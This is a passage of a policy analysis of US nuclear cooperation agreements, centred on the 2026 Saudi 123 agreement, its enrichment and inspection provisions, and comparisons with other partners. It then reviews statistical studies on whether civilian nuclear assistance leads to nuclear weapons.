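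The American veto works better against reprocessing than against enrichment. If a country's only reactors are American, the veto covers all the plutonium they make, even if the fuel came from other countries, such as Kazakhstan or France. But a country can avoid the veto on enrichment by using uranium from another supplier. So for a country that buys American reactors, the gold standard mainly adds a limit on enrichment.

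The United States can give its consent case by case, as it did for Japan's shipments of spent fuel to France in the 1970s, or in advance for a whole programme. Advance consent is much harder to use as leverage, because the United States would have to withdraw it from a partner with a running plant.

### How Congress reviews an agreement

The president sends Congress the agreement with a Nuclear Proliferation Assessment Statement, which explains how the agreement meets the nine conditions. Congress then has 90 days of continuous session to review the agreement, 30 for the foreign affairs committees and 60 for the full chambers. Long recesses do not count. If Congress does nothing, the agreement can enter into force.

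To stop a 123 agreement, both chambers of Congress must pass a joint resolution of disapproval. The president can veto it, so opponents in practice need two-thirds of each chamber. Blocking an agreement was easier before 1983, when the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not overturn executive decisions without giving the president a chance to veto. Congress has never blocked a 123 agreement in this way.

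Congress has had more success attaching conditions to agreements. In 1985 it let an agreement with China go ahead but barred exports until the president certified that China met certain non-proliferation requirements, which no president did until 1998.

A president can also exempt an agreement from one of the nine conditions if keeping the condition would seriously harm American non-proliferation aims. Congress must then vote to approve the agreement, as it did in 2008 for India, which would not put all its nuclear facilities under safeguards. The Saudi agreement has no exemption, so it does not need such a vote.

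### The United Arab Emirates and Taiwan

In April 2008 the UAE published a nuclear policy that ruled out enrichment and reprocessing at home. The agreement that President Obama sent to Congress in May 2009 made this policy legally binding when it took effect that December. The UAE had no enrichment industry to protect, and it had a reason to demonstrate good behaviour because Khan's network had run much of its trade through Dubai.

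Ten days after the agreement took effect, the UAE ordered four reactors from South Korea, which now supply about a quarter of the UAE's electricity. American companies received only subcontracts, which they got because the Korean design is derived from an American one.

The Emirati negotiators also guarded against being left with worse terms than their neighbours. In a minute attached to the agreement, the United States confirmed that the UAE's terms would be "no less favorable in scope and effect" than those of any other non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East. If a neighbour gets better terms, the UAE can ask for the details and for talks on amending its own agreement. The United States must consult but doesn't have to agree to a change, and the UAE's renunciation stands in the meantime.

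Emirati officials have previously suggested they might abandon the promise. After the 2015 nuclear deal let Iran continue enriching uranium, Ed Royce, then chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the UAE's ambassador had told him that the UAE no longer felt bound by it. The clause on better terms did not apply because the Iran deal was not a 123 agreement. The UAE has not tried to enrich uranium.

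Taiwan gave up even less in its 2014 agreement, which has no end date and replaced one from 1972. By 2014 the United States had already ended Taiwan's attempts at reprocessing, and Taiwan depended on American protection against China. Taiwan's last power reactor closed in May 2025.

Neither case is good evidence that the United States can persuade a government that really wants enrichment to give it up. Jordan refused the same terms. Vietnam signed an agreement in 2014, but its stated intention to buy fuel on the market appears only in the non-binding preamble. The gold standard may still be worth having where a partner will accept it, because a later government that changed its mind would have to publicly break or renegotiate a legal promise.

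### Japan and South Korea

Outside Europe, Japan has the most generous terms of any partner without nuclear weapons. Under its 1988 agreement it can reprocess American-origin fuel and use the plutonium at listed plants without asking each time. It can also enrich American-origin uranium to less than 20 percent. The United States may suspend its consent to prevent a serious increase in the risk of proliferation or in the threat to its own security, but it has never done so.

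The 30-year term of the U.S.-Japan agreement ended in July 2018, and the agreement now continues until either government gives six months' notice. Ending it would strand the spent fuel that Japan, a U.S. ally, plans to send to Rokkasho, which limits the leverage the United States gains from being able to withdraw.

South Korea wanted similar treatment when its own agreement came up for renewal. The new agreement, signed in 2015, gave advance consent for research on spent fuel, including the first step of pyroprocessing, a method that recovers plutonium together with other elements. It also allowed the two governments to agree in writing to enrichment below 20 percent after a joint high-level commission had considered the question, but for ten years Washington showed no wish to do so.

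President Trump reversed this position in November 2025. In a joint statement with President Lee Jae-myung, his administration supported a process leading to civilian enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea. It also approved South Korea's plan to build nuclear-powered submarines. According to the Arms Control Association, the two governments were still negotiating the scope of an enrichment programme as of 1 September 2026, and the programme would not include American technology.

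The submarines complicate these talks. A 123 agreement forbids any military use, so South Korea could not fuel a submarine with uranium covered by the 2015 agreement. It would need either a separate arrangement with the United States or uranium and equipment that did not depend on American supply.

South Korea has a better economic case for enrichment than most countries. It runs more than two dozen reactors, and its president says about 30 percent of its enriched uranium comes from Russia. It also has the Additional Protocol in force. But opinion polls regularly find that around 70 percent of South Koreans want their country to have nuclear weapons, and no inspection arrangement can remove the reason North Korea has given them to want such weapons.

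### The Saudi agreement

US Energy Secretary Chris Wright signed the Saudi agreement on 20 July 2026, and his Saudi counterpart, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, signed on 22 July. The administration sent it to Congress on 24 August, and Congress published it as House Document 119-191. The agreement runs for 30 years. Like the South Korean agreement, it sets out a procedure for enrichment rather than permitting or banning it. Unlike South Korea, Saudi Arabia has no power reactors and has refused the Additional Protocol.

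| Partner | Enrichment | Reprocessing | Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE (2009) | Renounced | Renounced | In force since 2010 |
| Taiwan (2014) | Renounced | Renounced | Taiwan applies its measures |
| Japan (1988) | Allowed below 20% | Allowed in advance at listed plants | In force since 1999 |
| South Korea (2015) | Possible below 20% after joint consultation | Advance consent for limited research | In force since 2004 |
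| Saudi Arabia (signed 2026) | Possible after a joint study; 5% cap at a plant with American technology, which a second study could raise to 20% | Not renounced; American consent needed for material under the agreement | Not required |

The two governments will begin a two-year Joint Enrichment and Conversion Study as soon as the agreement takes effect. After the study, uranium under the agreement "may be enriched if the parties agree in writing." The governments would then discuss the transfer of sensitive technology and work out separate arrangements for any plant.

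The text of the agreement, as quoted by the Arms Control Association, supports neither Trump's statement that it does not allow enrichment nor Nuclear Engineering International's report that he had given American consent in advance. The Center on Global Energy Policy at Columbia University reads it as leaving the decision, and any conditions, until after the study. The center is also somewhat reassured by a provision that keeps the development or demonstration of possible technologies in the United States. According to NPR's *Trump administration signs commercial nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia* (2026), an administration memo seen by the network similarly describes a legal pathway to cooperation on the fuel cycle that does not oblige the United States to transfer anything.

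If the agreement takes effect in December 2026, the study should end around December 2028, a few weeks before Trump leaves office. He could consent quickly, or the decision could fall to a successor with a very different view.

A strictly commercial study would probably find that an enrichment plant was not worth building. Saudi Arabia plans two reactors of 1,400 megawatts each, which would need about 350,000 SWU a year in total, worth $70 million at $200 per SWU. Orano's extension in France alone will have seven times that capacity. But under the agreement, the two governments are also to explore ways to "support the long-term commercial feasibility" of enrichment in both countries, which could include subsidies or guaranteed customers. The study's conclusion may therefore depend more on whether the governments want to support the plant than on whether it would be profitable without their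 help.

Two side letters on carrying out the agreement remain classified. Several senators, including the Republicans John Kennedy and Rand Paul, asked the administration in September to declassify them, and it declined. Senator Jeff Merkley, a Democrat who leads the opposition to the agreement, has read them and told reporters that he saw no reason to keep them secret, ETV Bharat reports.

### Reports of a "black box" and a ten-year wait

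The best-known details of Saudi enrichment come from the press and do not appear in the published text. The first is the "black box", the type of sale that the suppliers' 2011 criteria prefer. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) describes reports that the United States would use this approach to protect its enrichment technology on Saudi soil, with American staff building and running the plant.

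Black-box arrangements, which keep the design of the centrifuges from the people who operate the plant, have worked elsewhere. Urenco's plant in New Mexico and Orano's in southern France both use centrifuges supplied this way by a jointly owned European company. But the United States and France already had nuclear weapons and decades of experience with enrichment, so nobody worried that they would seize the machines to make a bomb. The United States has never supplied an enrichment plant to a country without nuclear weapons.

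It is also unclear which enrichment machines the United States would send. The New Mexico plant is the only large enrichment plant in the country, and Washington has no right to transfer the European technology used there. The agreement allows for technologies that still need development.

The Wall Street Journal reported that if the study does not support an American-built plant, Saudi Arabia could enrich uranium after ten years, on its own or with another supplier. The Arms Control Association suspects that a side letter contains both the ten-year wait and the black box.

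The published text contains no promise to refrain from enrichment outside the agreement, so Saudi Arabia could lawfully enrich its own uranium in its own centrifuges from the first day, even though critics treat the restraint as lasting ten years. If the report is accurate, the secret letter is stricter than the public agreement on this point, which makes the decision to classify it harder to understand.

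### Inspection at covered sites

The two governments signed a bilateral safeguards agreement, which the IAEA would carry out, in place of the Additional Protocol. The agency's board has to approve it before any nuclear cooperation can begin. The agreement adds to the ordinary safeguards that Saudi Arabia already accepts. Until 2024 the kingdom was exempt from most inspections under an arrangement intended for countries with very little nuclear material.

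The new rules apply at "covered sites", where any conversion, enrichment, fuel fabrication or reprocessing under the 123 agreement must take place. Within 180 days, Saudi Arabia must give the IAEA a list of the sites, a description of each building and what happens in it, details of related research and equipment manufacturing, and a ten-year plan for its fuel cycle. It must update the information every year.

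At a covered site, inspectors would have much the same short-notice access as under the Additional Protocol, and could take environmental samples. Elsewhere, only ordinary safeguards would apply. The arrangement would apparently not cover a uranium mine or mill that Saudi Arabia ran by itself, or a workshop that made centrifuges without American help. If a visit to a covered site leaves a question unresolved, the two governments must consult the agency about it, but Saudi Arabia does not have to open another location to inspectors.

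FDD (2026), a Washington research group that favours strict limits on enrichment, considers this the main gap. Almost every other country with a 123 agreement has the Additional Protocol in force. The IAEA's Rafael Grossi has nevertheless called the inspection provisions satisfactory. He is well placed to judge how inspections would work at the covered sites, but his agency promotes the Additional Protocol for everywhere else.

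South Korea's case shows how much the protocol can add. A few months after ratifying it in February 2004, the country told the IAEA that South Korean scientists had enriched about 200 milligrams of uranium, to as much as 77 percent uranium-235, in an undeclared laser experiment in 2000. Inspectors had not found the experiment, even though they regularly inspected the country's large nuclear industry.

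There is no evidence that Saudi Arabia has done anything of this kind. The administration's assessment mentions reports of an undeclared nuclear site near al-Uyaynah, on which the Saudi government declined to comment, and of a plant for making yellowcake with Chinese help, which it denied. The Additional Protocol would let inspectors check these reports. Since both could be wrong, inspections might benefit Saudi Arabia as much as its critics.

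### Rival suppliers and American influence

Secretary of State Marco Rubio argues that the agreement stops Saudi Arabia from building its nuclear programme with China and Russia. Saudi Arabia has asked Chinese, Russian, French and South Korean companies to bid for its first two reactors. As a senator, Rubio co-wrote a bill that would have required the gold standard and the Additional Protocol in any Saudi agreement.

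The argument is strongest for reactors. Suppliers can sell them to Saudi Arabia without the Additional Protocol, and a Chinese or Russian sale would give Washington no say over the spent fuel. The 123 agreement would give the United States a veto over reprocessing fuel from American reactors, a say in the decision about enrichment, and knowledge of what its companies were building. Saudi Arabia can lawfully enrich uranium under the NPT anyway, so supporters can fairly compare the agreement with a Saudi programme without American limits, rather than with the gold standard, which Riyadh has refused.

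The argument that Saudi Arabia could turn to China or Russia is weaker for enrichment. Both countries belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose criteria normally require buyers of sensitive technology to have an Additional Protocol. Neither has sold any such technology to Saudi Arabia, although both cooperate with it on nuclear energy. Russia's Rosatom also makes money from lifetime fuel contracts, so it has little reason to help a customer make its own fuel.

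Saudi Arabia's conduct suggests that the United States had more leverage than Rubio's argument implies. The two governments negotiated for more than ten years, and in that time Riyadh did not order reactors from another country, though it could have done so on easier terms. The delay may have had other causes, such as cost or hopes for a wider defence agreement, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the Saudis were about to turn to China.

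American sales are not certain either. According to The Straits Times' *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact*, the deal calls for AP1000 reactors, a project worth tens of billions of dollars to Westinghouse. Under the agreement, Saudi Arabia will work with "qualified suppliers", but the two governments can add any company to the list of suppliers, including a foreign one. Supporters of the Indian agreement made similar promises of sales, but no American company has sold India a reactor since 2008.

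### Precedent and the risk of seizure

The UAE is the first government with grounds to ask for the Saudi terms, but its claim is complicated because the Saudi agreement also has burdens that the Emirati one lacks. In a November report quoted by the Jewish Telegraphic Agency, the Congressional Research Service notes that the UAE has no qualified-supplier provisions and no bilateral safeguards agreement. Washington could argue that the two packages are different but equally favourable. The UAE could reply that it gave up enrichment permanently, while Saudi Arabia got a study of how to start enriching.

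The effect on Iran may be more serious. Matthew Bunn, a proliferation specialist at Harvard, told NPR that Iran would be less likely to accept intrusive inspections if Saudi Arabia did not have to. Iran already argues that it is the only country being asked to forgo enrichment. Senator Kennedy objected that it made no sense to stop one Middle Eastern country from getting a weapon while encouraging another. Senator John Cornyn called the comparison "a false equivalency", arguing that Iran wanted a weapon and that inspectors would notice if Saudi Arabia changed course.

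Cornyn is right that the two records differ, but the Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, said in 2018 that if Iran developed a bomb, Saudi Arabia would follow "as soon as possible". In its assessment, the administration describes his statements as concerning but weighs them against the kingdom's repeated support for the NPT. The statements and the support could both be sincere. Nuclear latency matters for a government that does not want a bomb today but says publicly when it would want one.

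Changes at the suppliers' group could also follow. The United States pushed for the group's Additional Protocol criterion, but the administration's assessment does not discuss how the Saudi agreement fits it. American lawyers might rely on a phrase in the criteria that accepts other "appropriate" safeguards agreements with the IAEA for a country whose protocol is still pending. That reading would be strained, because Saudi Arabia has no protocol pending, and it would let China and Russia interpret the phrase just as loosely.

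Seizure is a danger only if somebody builds the plant, but a plant able to fuel the two planned Saudi reactors could, if its owner rearranged it, make material for about 65 significant quantities a year from natural uranium. The 5 percent cap would protect against this only as long as the operator observed it. Under a black box, American operators would observe the cap, and they could probably disable the machines before leaving. They would find it harder to remove tonnes of uranium enriched to 5 percent, which a small secret plant could finish enriching with less than a quarter of the work needed to start from natural uranium.

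Saudi Arabia could also learn from the plant without seizing it. Saudi regulators would need some information to license it, and Saudi officials would have to describe it to the IAEA. According to the administration's assessment, the country lacks comprehensive export controls, so leaked knowledge or parts might leave the country. The plant would also need protection from attack, because the Houthis in Yemen have struck Saudi infrastructure.

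Most of these dangers come from a plant that the agreement does not yet permit, and a future president could avoid them by refusing consent. The lack of an Additional Protocol, however, would matter from the start. Washington could have asked for one without settling the enrichment question, as it did with South Korea.

### Waiting to enter into force

The agreement had not entered into force by 4 December 2026. Because Congress was in recess when the administration submitted it, the 90 days began only on 14 September and were due to end on 13 December. Merkley and Senator Ed Markey introduced a resolution of disapproval on 15 October and expected a Senate vote in early December. Aides from both parties thought the vote would be close. Merkley conceded that the House could not vote before the deadline, so the resolution could not stop the agreement even if the Senate passed it.

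The agreement does not enter into force automatically when the review ends. The two governments must still exchange diplomatic notes, and Merkley said they had not exchanged all the necessary documents. In *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), AGSI, a Washington research institute that studies the Gulf, expected the agreement to enter into force later in December.

Trump may hold up the agreement himself. On 23 July, a day after announcing it, he wrote that it was "totally subject" to Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, the 2020 agreements under which several Arab states recognised Israel. The text contains no such condition, and he sent it to Congress unchanged. Saudi Arabia has long said it will recognise Israel only in return for a Palestinian state, which Israel's government opposes. Trump could enforce his condition by delaying the exchange of notes, but that would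 also delay the reactor sales he has used to justify the deal.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January. Merkley and Markey have promised to keep trying to stop or tighten the agreement. Congress could bar exports until Saudi Arabia adopts the Additional Protocol, much as it put conditions on exports to China in 1985. Trump could veto such a bill, so its supporters would need many Republican votes to override him or would have to attach it to a larger bill that he was unwilling to reject.

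## What the record shows about reactors, sensitive technology and bombs

Most of the ten states that have built nuclear weapons did not do so through a civilian enrichment plant, the route that critics of the Saudi agreement fear. Nine of the ten still have nuclear weapons, and South Africa dismantled its six around the end of the Cold War.

| State and first weapon | Bomb material | Where the material came from | Foreign civilian help |
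|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1945 | Highly enriched uranium and plutonium | Military plants | None |
| Soviet Union, 1949 | Plutonium | Military plants | None |
| Britain, 1952 | Plutonium | Military plants | None |
| France, 1960 | Plutonium | State reactors that also made electricity | Little |
| China, 1964 | Highly enriched uranium | Military plant with Soviet parts | Soviet research reactor |
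| Israel, 1967 | Plutonium | Secret reactor and reprocessing plant, both French-built | American research reactor |
| India, 1974 | Plutonium | Civilian research reactor and an uninspected reprocessing plant | Canadian reactor, American heavy water |
| South Africa, about 1979 | Highly enriched uranium | Enrichment plant that the government called civilian | American research reactor |
| Pakistan, about 1990 | Highly enriched uranium | Secret military centrifuge plant | Canadian power reactor |
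| North Korea, 2006 | Plutonium | Home-built reactor and reprocessing plant | Soviet research reactor |

Israel, South Africa and Pakistan did not test their first weapons immediately, so the dates for those weapons are estimates. The dates for Israel and Pakistan come from *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009).

India is the only country that made its first bomb with material from a reactor another country had supplied as civilian aid. According to the National Research Council's *Proliferation Risk in Nuclear Fuel Cycles* (2011), India's test challenged the assumption that governments could safely share civilian fuel-cycle technology.

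France and South Africa are harder to classify. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) recounts that French officials chose a reactor design that could make weapons-grade plutonium without foreign supplies, and used the same reactors to generate electricity. South Africa cited its nuclear power plans to justify the enrichment plant that later produced the uranium for its bombs. North Korea also said it wanted nuclear electricity, but satellite images from the early 2000s showed that its reactors were not connected to power lines.

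Foreign governments contributed more directly to bombs when they supplied sensitive technology. In 1958 Israel had an atomic energy commission and a small research reactor. France then built it a large reactor and a reprocessing plant, gave it a weapon design and let Israeli observers watch French nuclear tests. Israel had a weapon by 1967. In the 1980s China gave Pakistan highly enriched uranium, a weapon design and help with enrichment.

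Four statistical studies compare countries that built bombs with countries that received civilian nuclear help and built none. A list of successful bomb programmes can't show how risky that help is, because it leaves out the second group.

### Agreements, sensitive aid and technical projects

*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) uses the broadest measure of help, covering more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Fuhrmann finds that countries receiving civilian help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to complete a bomb, especially if they also faced a security threat. He includes help that most governments consider harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research and power reactors, and concludes that no nuclear assistance is "proliferation-proof".

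However, agreements are an imprecise measure of help. More than twenty countries in his data, including Denmark, Ireland and New Zealand, signed agreements related to nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. Governments may also sign an agreement and then exchange very little.

Kroenig counts only sensitive assistance, which he defines as help with enrichment or reprocessing plants, the supply of a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, or help in designing and building a weapon. He finds twelve recipients between 1945 and 2000: China, Israel, Japan, Pakistan, Taiwan, Iraq, Brazil, Egypt, Iran, Algeria, Libya and North Korea. Of these, China, Israel and Pakistan acquired nuclear weapons in that period, and North Korea did so later.

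His data contain 5,901 observations, each covering one country in one year. He finds that countries that had received sensitive assistance were about eight times as likely to acquire a bomb in a given year as those that had not, after allowing for wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances, trade and type of government. Among countries that already had a weapons programme, those that had received assistance were a little over four times as likely to acquire one.

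The estimate of eight times is very uncertain. His coefficient and its standard error imply a 95 percent range from about 2 to 28 times. The result holds if he drops any one of the three successful recipients, but not if he drops two, because that leaves only one success.

The effect of the help is also hard to separate from the recipient's desire for a bomb. The Soviet Union helped China partly to strengthen it against an American attack, and countries don't give weapon designs to governments that want only electricity. Kroenig tries to correct for this by comparing recipients with similar countries that received no such help, and the estimate rises to about 13 times. But he can match countries only on measured characteristics, which don't include a leader's private intentions.

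In a footnote, Kroenig reports a separate test of help with research or power reactors. Countries that had received such help were, if anything, less likely to acquire a bomb, although the result was statistically significant in only some versions of the test. He suggests that some governments may have accepted reactors in exchange for giving up weapons, as the NPT intended.

In a 2014 study that Miller cites, Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow looked at technical aid from the IAEA. Since 1958, the agency has helped developing countries with projects ranging from cancer treatment to uranium mining. In 1977 it stopped offering help with enrichment and reprocessing, but it continued to help with other parts of the fuel cycle, such as prospecting for uranium, making fuel and running reactors.

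Brown and Kaplow find that countries with more of these fuel-cycle projects were more likely to have a weapons programme between 1972 and 2000. A country with the average number of projects running at a time, 0.7, had an estimated 0.14 percent chance of having a weapons programme. With 4.1 projects, the chance was 0.75 percent, which is more than five times as high but still very low.

Aid for fuel-cycle projects could make a weapons programme cheaper, and a government that already wanted weapons could also ask for the most useful aid. There is some weak evidence for the first effect, because countries that started weapons programmes tended to have more fuel-cycle projects three years earlier. The sums involved favour the second explanation. The IAEA spent about $6.6 million on fuel-cycle projects worldwide in 2010, which seems too little to change many governments' minds about building a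 bomb. Requests for such aid may be more useful as a warning of what a government wants.

### Power reactors

Miller sets aside research reactors and cooperation agreements and looks at whether a country had a power reactor running or under construction. This narrower question is closer to the choice suppliers face.

By his count, 28 countries had such a programme between 1945 and 2009 and never pursued nuclear weapons. Seventeen countries pursued weapons after 1954, when the first power reactor began supplying a grid. Only five of them (Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan) began work on a power reactor before pursuing weapons. Only Argentina had a power reactor running by then, and scholars disagree about whether it wanted a bomb at all.

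Between 1954 and 2000, countries with a running power reactor had a 0.17 percent chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year, compared with 0.25 percent for other countries. Including reactors under construction reverses the comparison, with a 0.51 percent chance for countries with a nuclear energy programme and 0.20 percent for those without one. However, the 0.51 percent figure is based on only four weapons programmes in 780 country-years. One of the four was in Iran, which had suspended work on its reactor when the weapons programme began.

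Countries with nuclear energy also tend to be richer and more industrial, which makes a bomb easier to build. In nine statistical models, most of which control for such differences, Miller finds no statistically significant effect of nuclear energy, and seven of the estimates are negative. In the model that controls for wealth and industry and counts reactors under construction, the estimated odds of starting a weapons programme are 40 percent higher with nuclear energy, while industrial capacity multiplies them by about seven.

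Nuclear energy also made little difference to whether a weapons programme succeeded. Four of the nine countries that had both nuclear energy and weapons programmes built a bomb, as did three of the eight that had only a weapons programme. This comparison depends on how North Korea is classified. Miller places it in the second group because it never had a working nuclear energy programme. Moving it to the first group would change the success rates to 50 percent with nuclear energy and about 29 percent without.

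Few countries have sought nuclear weapons, so these tests could easily miss a moderate effect. The results are better evidence against the old belief that power reactors commonly lead to bombs than for the claim that reactors add no risk.

### How reactors can restrain a weapons programme

The risk of proliferation does not clearly rise when a country gets a power reactor, even though the reactor gives it trained engineers and a supply of plutonium. Miller attributes this to two political effects, both of which depend on other governments wanting to stop proliferation.

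First, a nuclear power programme draws attention. A country that builds power reactors buys equipment abroad, usually accepts inspectors and gives intelligence agencies obvious places to watch. Miller checked 60 declassified American assessments of countries that were pursuing nuclear weapons. The assessments underestimated the weapons programme in 15 percent of cases where the country also had a nuclear energy programme, and in 52 percent of cases where it did not.

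American assessments of weapons programmes were not much more accurate for countries with nuclear energy than for others, and only about a third were right in either group. They overestimated the programme in 48 percent of cases where the country had nuclear energy, compared with 15 percent elsewhere. American analysts seem to have been more suspicious of countries with reactors, which probably made it harder for those countries to build a bomb unnoticed. The US government chose which assessments to declassify, so the available ones may be unrepresentative.

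Iraq exploited outsiders' focus on reactors. In 1983, two years after Israel bombed an Iraqi research reactor, the CIA identified no weapons programme and thought Iraq's prospects of building a bomb depended on buying another reactor, preferably one for power. By then Iraq was turning to enrichment, largely unnoticed.

The second effect is dependence on foreign fuel suppliers. Sweden started its nuclear energy programme in the late 1940s partly to prepare for a bomb. By the early 1960s, its planners had concluded that reactors using enriched uranium made more financial sense than ones using natural uranium. The United States would supply the enriched uranium, which it priced low to encourage such choices, and would insist on inspections. Sweden could then not use its power reactors for weapons without risking its electricity plans.

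Taiwan faced a similar choice in 1977, when the United States demanded that it end its reprocessing work. Most officials at a meeting on how to respond said that Taiwan had to accept. Nuclear plants would soon provide half of its electricity, and the Americans controlled the fuel. But Taiwan also relied on the United States for its defence, so the threat to its fuel supply may not have been decisive. Miller's other examples, Sweden, Japan and South Korea, were also friendly to the United States. He therefore treats the four cases as evidence that the effect is plausible, not as proof of it.

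### Why the studies disagree

| Study | What it counts as help | Years | Outcome | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuhrmann | Civilian cooperation agreements | 1950–2000 | Starting a weapons programme or building a bomb | Higher risk, especially under threat |
| Kroenig | Sensitive assistance, including weapon designs | 1945–2000 | Building a bomb | About eight times the risk |
| Brown and Kaplow | IAEA fuel-cycle projects | 1972–2000 | Having a weapons programme | Higher risk with more projects |
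| Miller | Power reactors running or under construction | 1954–2000 | Starting a weapons programme or building a bomb | No clear effect |

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counts. A country can sign agreements, train scientists and receive IAEA help for years without building a power station, as Libya did. Fuhrmann counts such a country as a recipient of help, while Miller counts it as a country without nuclear energy. Both could be right if general nuclear knowledge makes weapons easier to build but a large power industry is something suppliers can threaten.

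Fuhrmann and Miller disagree about power reactors, which Fuhrmann includes among the kinds of help that raise the risk. Miller's evidence is better on this point because he looks at reactors on which construction at least began. Kroenig's footnote also supports Miller. But Miller leaves out research reactors, and India's bomb is a reason to worry about those.

The results also depend on the years studied. In the 1950s and 1960s suppliers asked for few safeguards, and the Soviet Union and France deliberately helped China and Israel, respectively, towards a bomb. In Brown and Kaplow's analysis, which begins in 1972, neither Fuhrmann's measure nor Kroenig's has a statistically significant effect. Stricter rules after India's test might explain this, or the shorter period might contain too few cases to detect an effect. Miller finds no effect of nuclear energy after 1968 either.

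The hardest problem is that some governments sought civilian help because they already wanted a bomb. Five countries (France, North Korea, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan) began building power reactors after their weapons programmes had started, and Sweden planned both together. Researchers try to address this by measuring help at least a year before the outcome. This works poorly if a leader secretly decided to seek a bomb long before the date historians give for the programme's start.

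Together, the studies support restricting sensitive technologies more tightly than reactors. The evidence that sensitive assistance leads to bombs rests on few countries, but it is consistent with the ability of enrichment and reprocessing plants to make bomb material, and with the histories of China, Israel and Pakistan. The evidence that power reactors lead to bombs is weak. However, the reactors in Miller's data mostly came with inspection and foreign fuel, and he attributes his result largely to such conditions. He would not expect the same result if suppliers dropped them.

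Miller also argues that the United States should stop demanding the gold standard. He says the demand drives customers to Russia and other suppliers, which reduces Washington's influence, and that quiet diplomacy and threats of sanctions can discourage enrichment instead. His argument about lost influence fits his evidence on dependence. But he does not compare customers that gave up enrichment with customers that kept the option, so his statistics do not show that the gold standard is unnecessary.

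### Countries with plants but no bomb

Miller uses data compiled by Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach, which include 21 countries that built an enrichment or reprocessing plant but never acquired nuclear weapons. Another ten countries built such plants and did acquire weapons, so about a third of the 31 went on to acquire them. The count includes laboratories and pilot plants as well as commercial plants.

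Fifteen of the 21 also had nuclear energy programmes. Six of the fifteen (Argentina, Brazil, Germany, Iran, Japan and the Netherlands) still have an enrichment or reprocessing plant, though Iran's may no longer work. Belgium, Canada, Italy, Romania, South Korea, Sweden and Taiwan no longer have one, and neither do the successors to Czechoslovakia and Yugoslavia. More than half of the fifteen gave up nuclear latency, some under American pressure and others because their plants had little commercial use.

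Some researchers think latency, the ability to build a bomb quickly, brings many of the advantages of having one. A country with this ability may be able to deter an attack or get better terms from an ally. It can also avoid the sanctions and the arms race that a weapon might cause. Miller replies that latency probably changes the balance of power much less than a bomb does, and that a country without nuclear weapons can't start a nuclear war.

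Iran has experienced both the advantages and the dangers of enriching uranium. Its centrifuges won it concessions in 2015 that European governments had refused ten years earlier, but they did not protect it from attack in 2025.

Israel also bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007, so avoiding enrichment and reprocessing plants does not guarantee safety from attack. Japan, Germany and the Netherlands have kept theirs without being attacked or seriously threatened over them. Other governments apparently care more about who owns a plant, and whether inspectors can see it, than about its technical capacity.

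The ability to build a bomb can even create opponents of building one. After North Korea's 2006 test, officials in Japan's nuclear industry objected to any discussion of Japanese nuclear weapons because the discussion might endanger their reprocessing plans. Their large business depended on imported uranium and other countries' trust. A small plant with no commercial customers would not give its operators the same reason to object.

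### Kennedy's forecast

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have military nuclear capabilities by the 1970s. According to Asterisk, he was relying on a secret study from his defence secretary, Robert McNamara. The study listed eight countries that might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Many more could follow, because the cost might fall to between a half and a fifth of what it had been.

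Four of the eight countries built nuclear weapons, though only China and Israel had done so by 1973. The study did not name Pakistan or North Korea. Kennedy overestimated how many countries would build nuclear weapons, but his range was not far off as a forecast of how many would be able to make bomb material, since 31 eventually had an enrichment or reprocessing plant of some kind.

The mistake was reasonable at the time. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country had yet resisted the temptation to build a bomb once it physically could. Only three countries had one when he wrote, too few to support a general rule.

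### Why only nine?

The simplest explanation is that most governments did not want nuclear weapons. Only 20 countries have ever seriously pursued them, counting Miller's 17 plus the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. Most of the 28 countries that had nuclear energy but never pursued weapons had the industry to try, and several, including Finland and both German states, were close to powerful rivals. A shortage of technology therefore can't be the main reason they held back.

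Lack of demand does less to explain the ten countries that started weapons programmes and did not finish them: Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Egypt, Iran, Iraq, Libya, South Korea, Syria and Taiwan. War and inspections ended Iraq's programme, and an Israeli air strike destroyed Syria's reactor. American pressure stopped South Korea and Taiwan. Egypt asked the Soviet Union and then China for help with sensitive technology in the 1960s, and both refused. A change in demand better fits Argentina and Brazil, which returned to civilian government and began to inspect each other.

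A country that trusts an ally to defend it has less need for its own bomb. Of the four countries on McNamara's list that never built one, Australia, Japan and West Germany were American allies, and only Sweden was neutral. India, Israel and South Africa had no ally pledged to defend them, and China had fallen out with the Soviet Union before its first test. But Britain and France built bombs even though they were American allies.

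The statistics are less clear than these cases. Kroenig estimates that a defence pact with a nuclear-armed state cuts a country's yearly risk of acquiring a bomb by about 83 percent, but the margin of error includes the possibility of no effect. Brown and Kaplow find a slightly higher chance of a weapons programme among countries with such a pact. A pact can remain in force while the ally loses confidence in it, as South Korea did in the early 1970s.

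Sanctions have rarely forced a government to abandon a bomb it was determined to have. South African leaders expected sanctions to continue because of apartheid, whatever they did about weapons. The United States imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan in the late 1970s but waived them when it had other priorities. France faced none because it built its bomb before American policy became stricter.

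But judging sanctions only by these cases is misleading, because a government that gives in to a threat avoids the penalty. Taiwan's decision in 1977 was a success for the threat of sanctions, which the United States did not have to impose. Threats seem to work best when they are made early, against a country that depends on trade with whoever makes them. Foreign suppliers of reactor fuel also have the most leverage in these situations.

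**The treaty and the norm.** The NPT lets a country show its neighbours that it is not seeking a bomb, which gives them less reason to seek one. Regional treaties add to this reassurance. For example, all 33 countries in Latin America and the Caribbean have joined the nuclear-weapon-free zone created there in 1967. Asterisk suggests that the resulting norm, a shared belief that acquiring the bomb is wrong, may matter more than guarantees, controls or sanctions.

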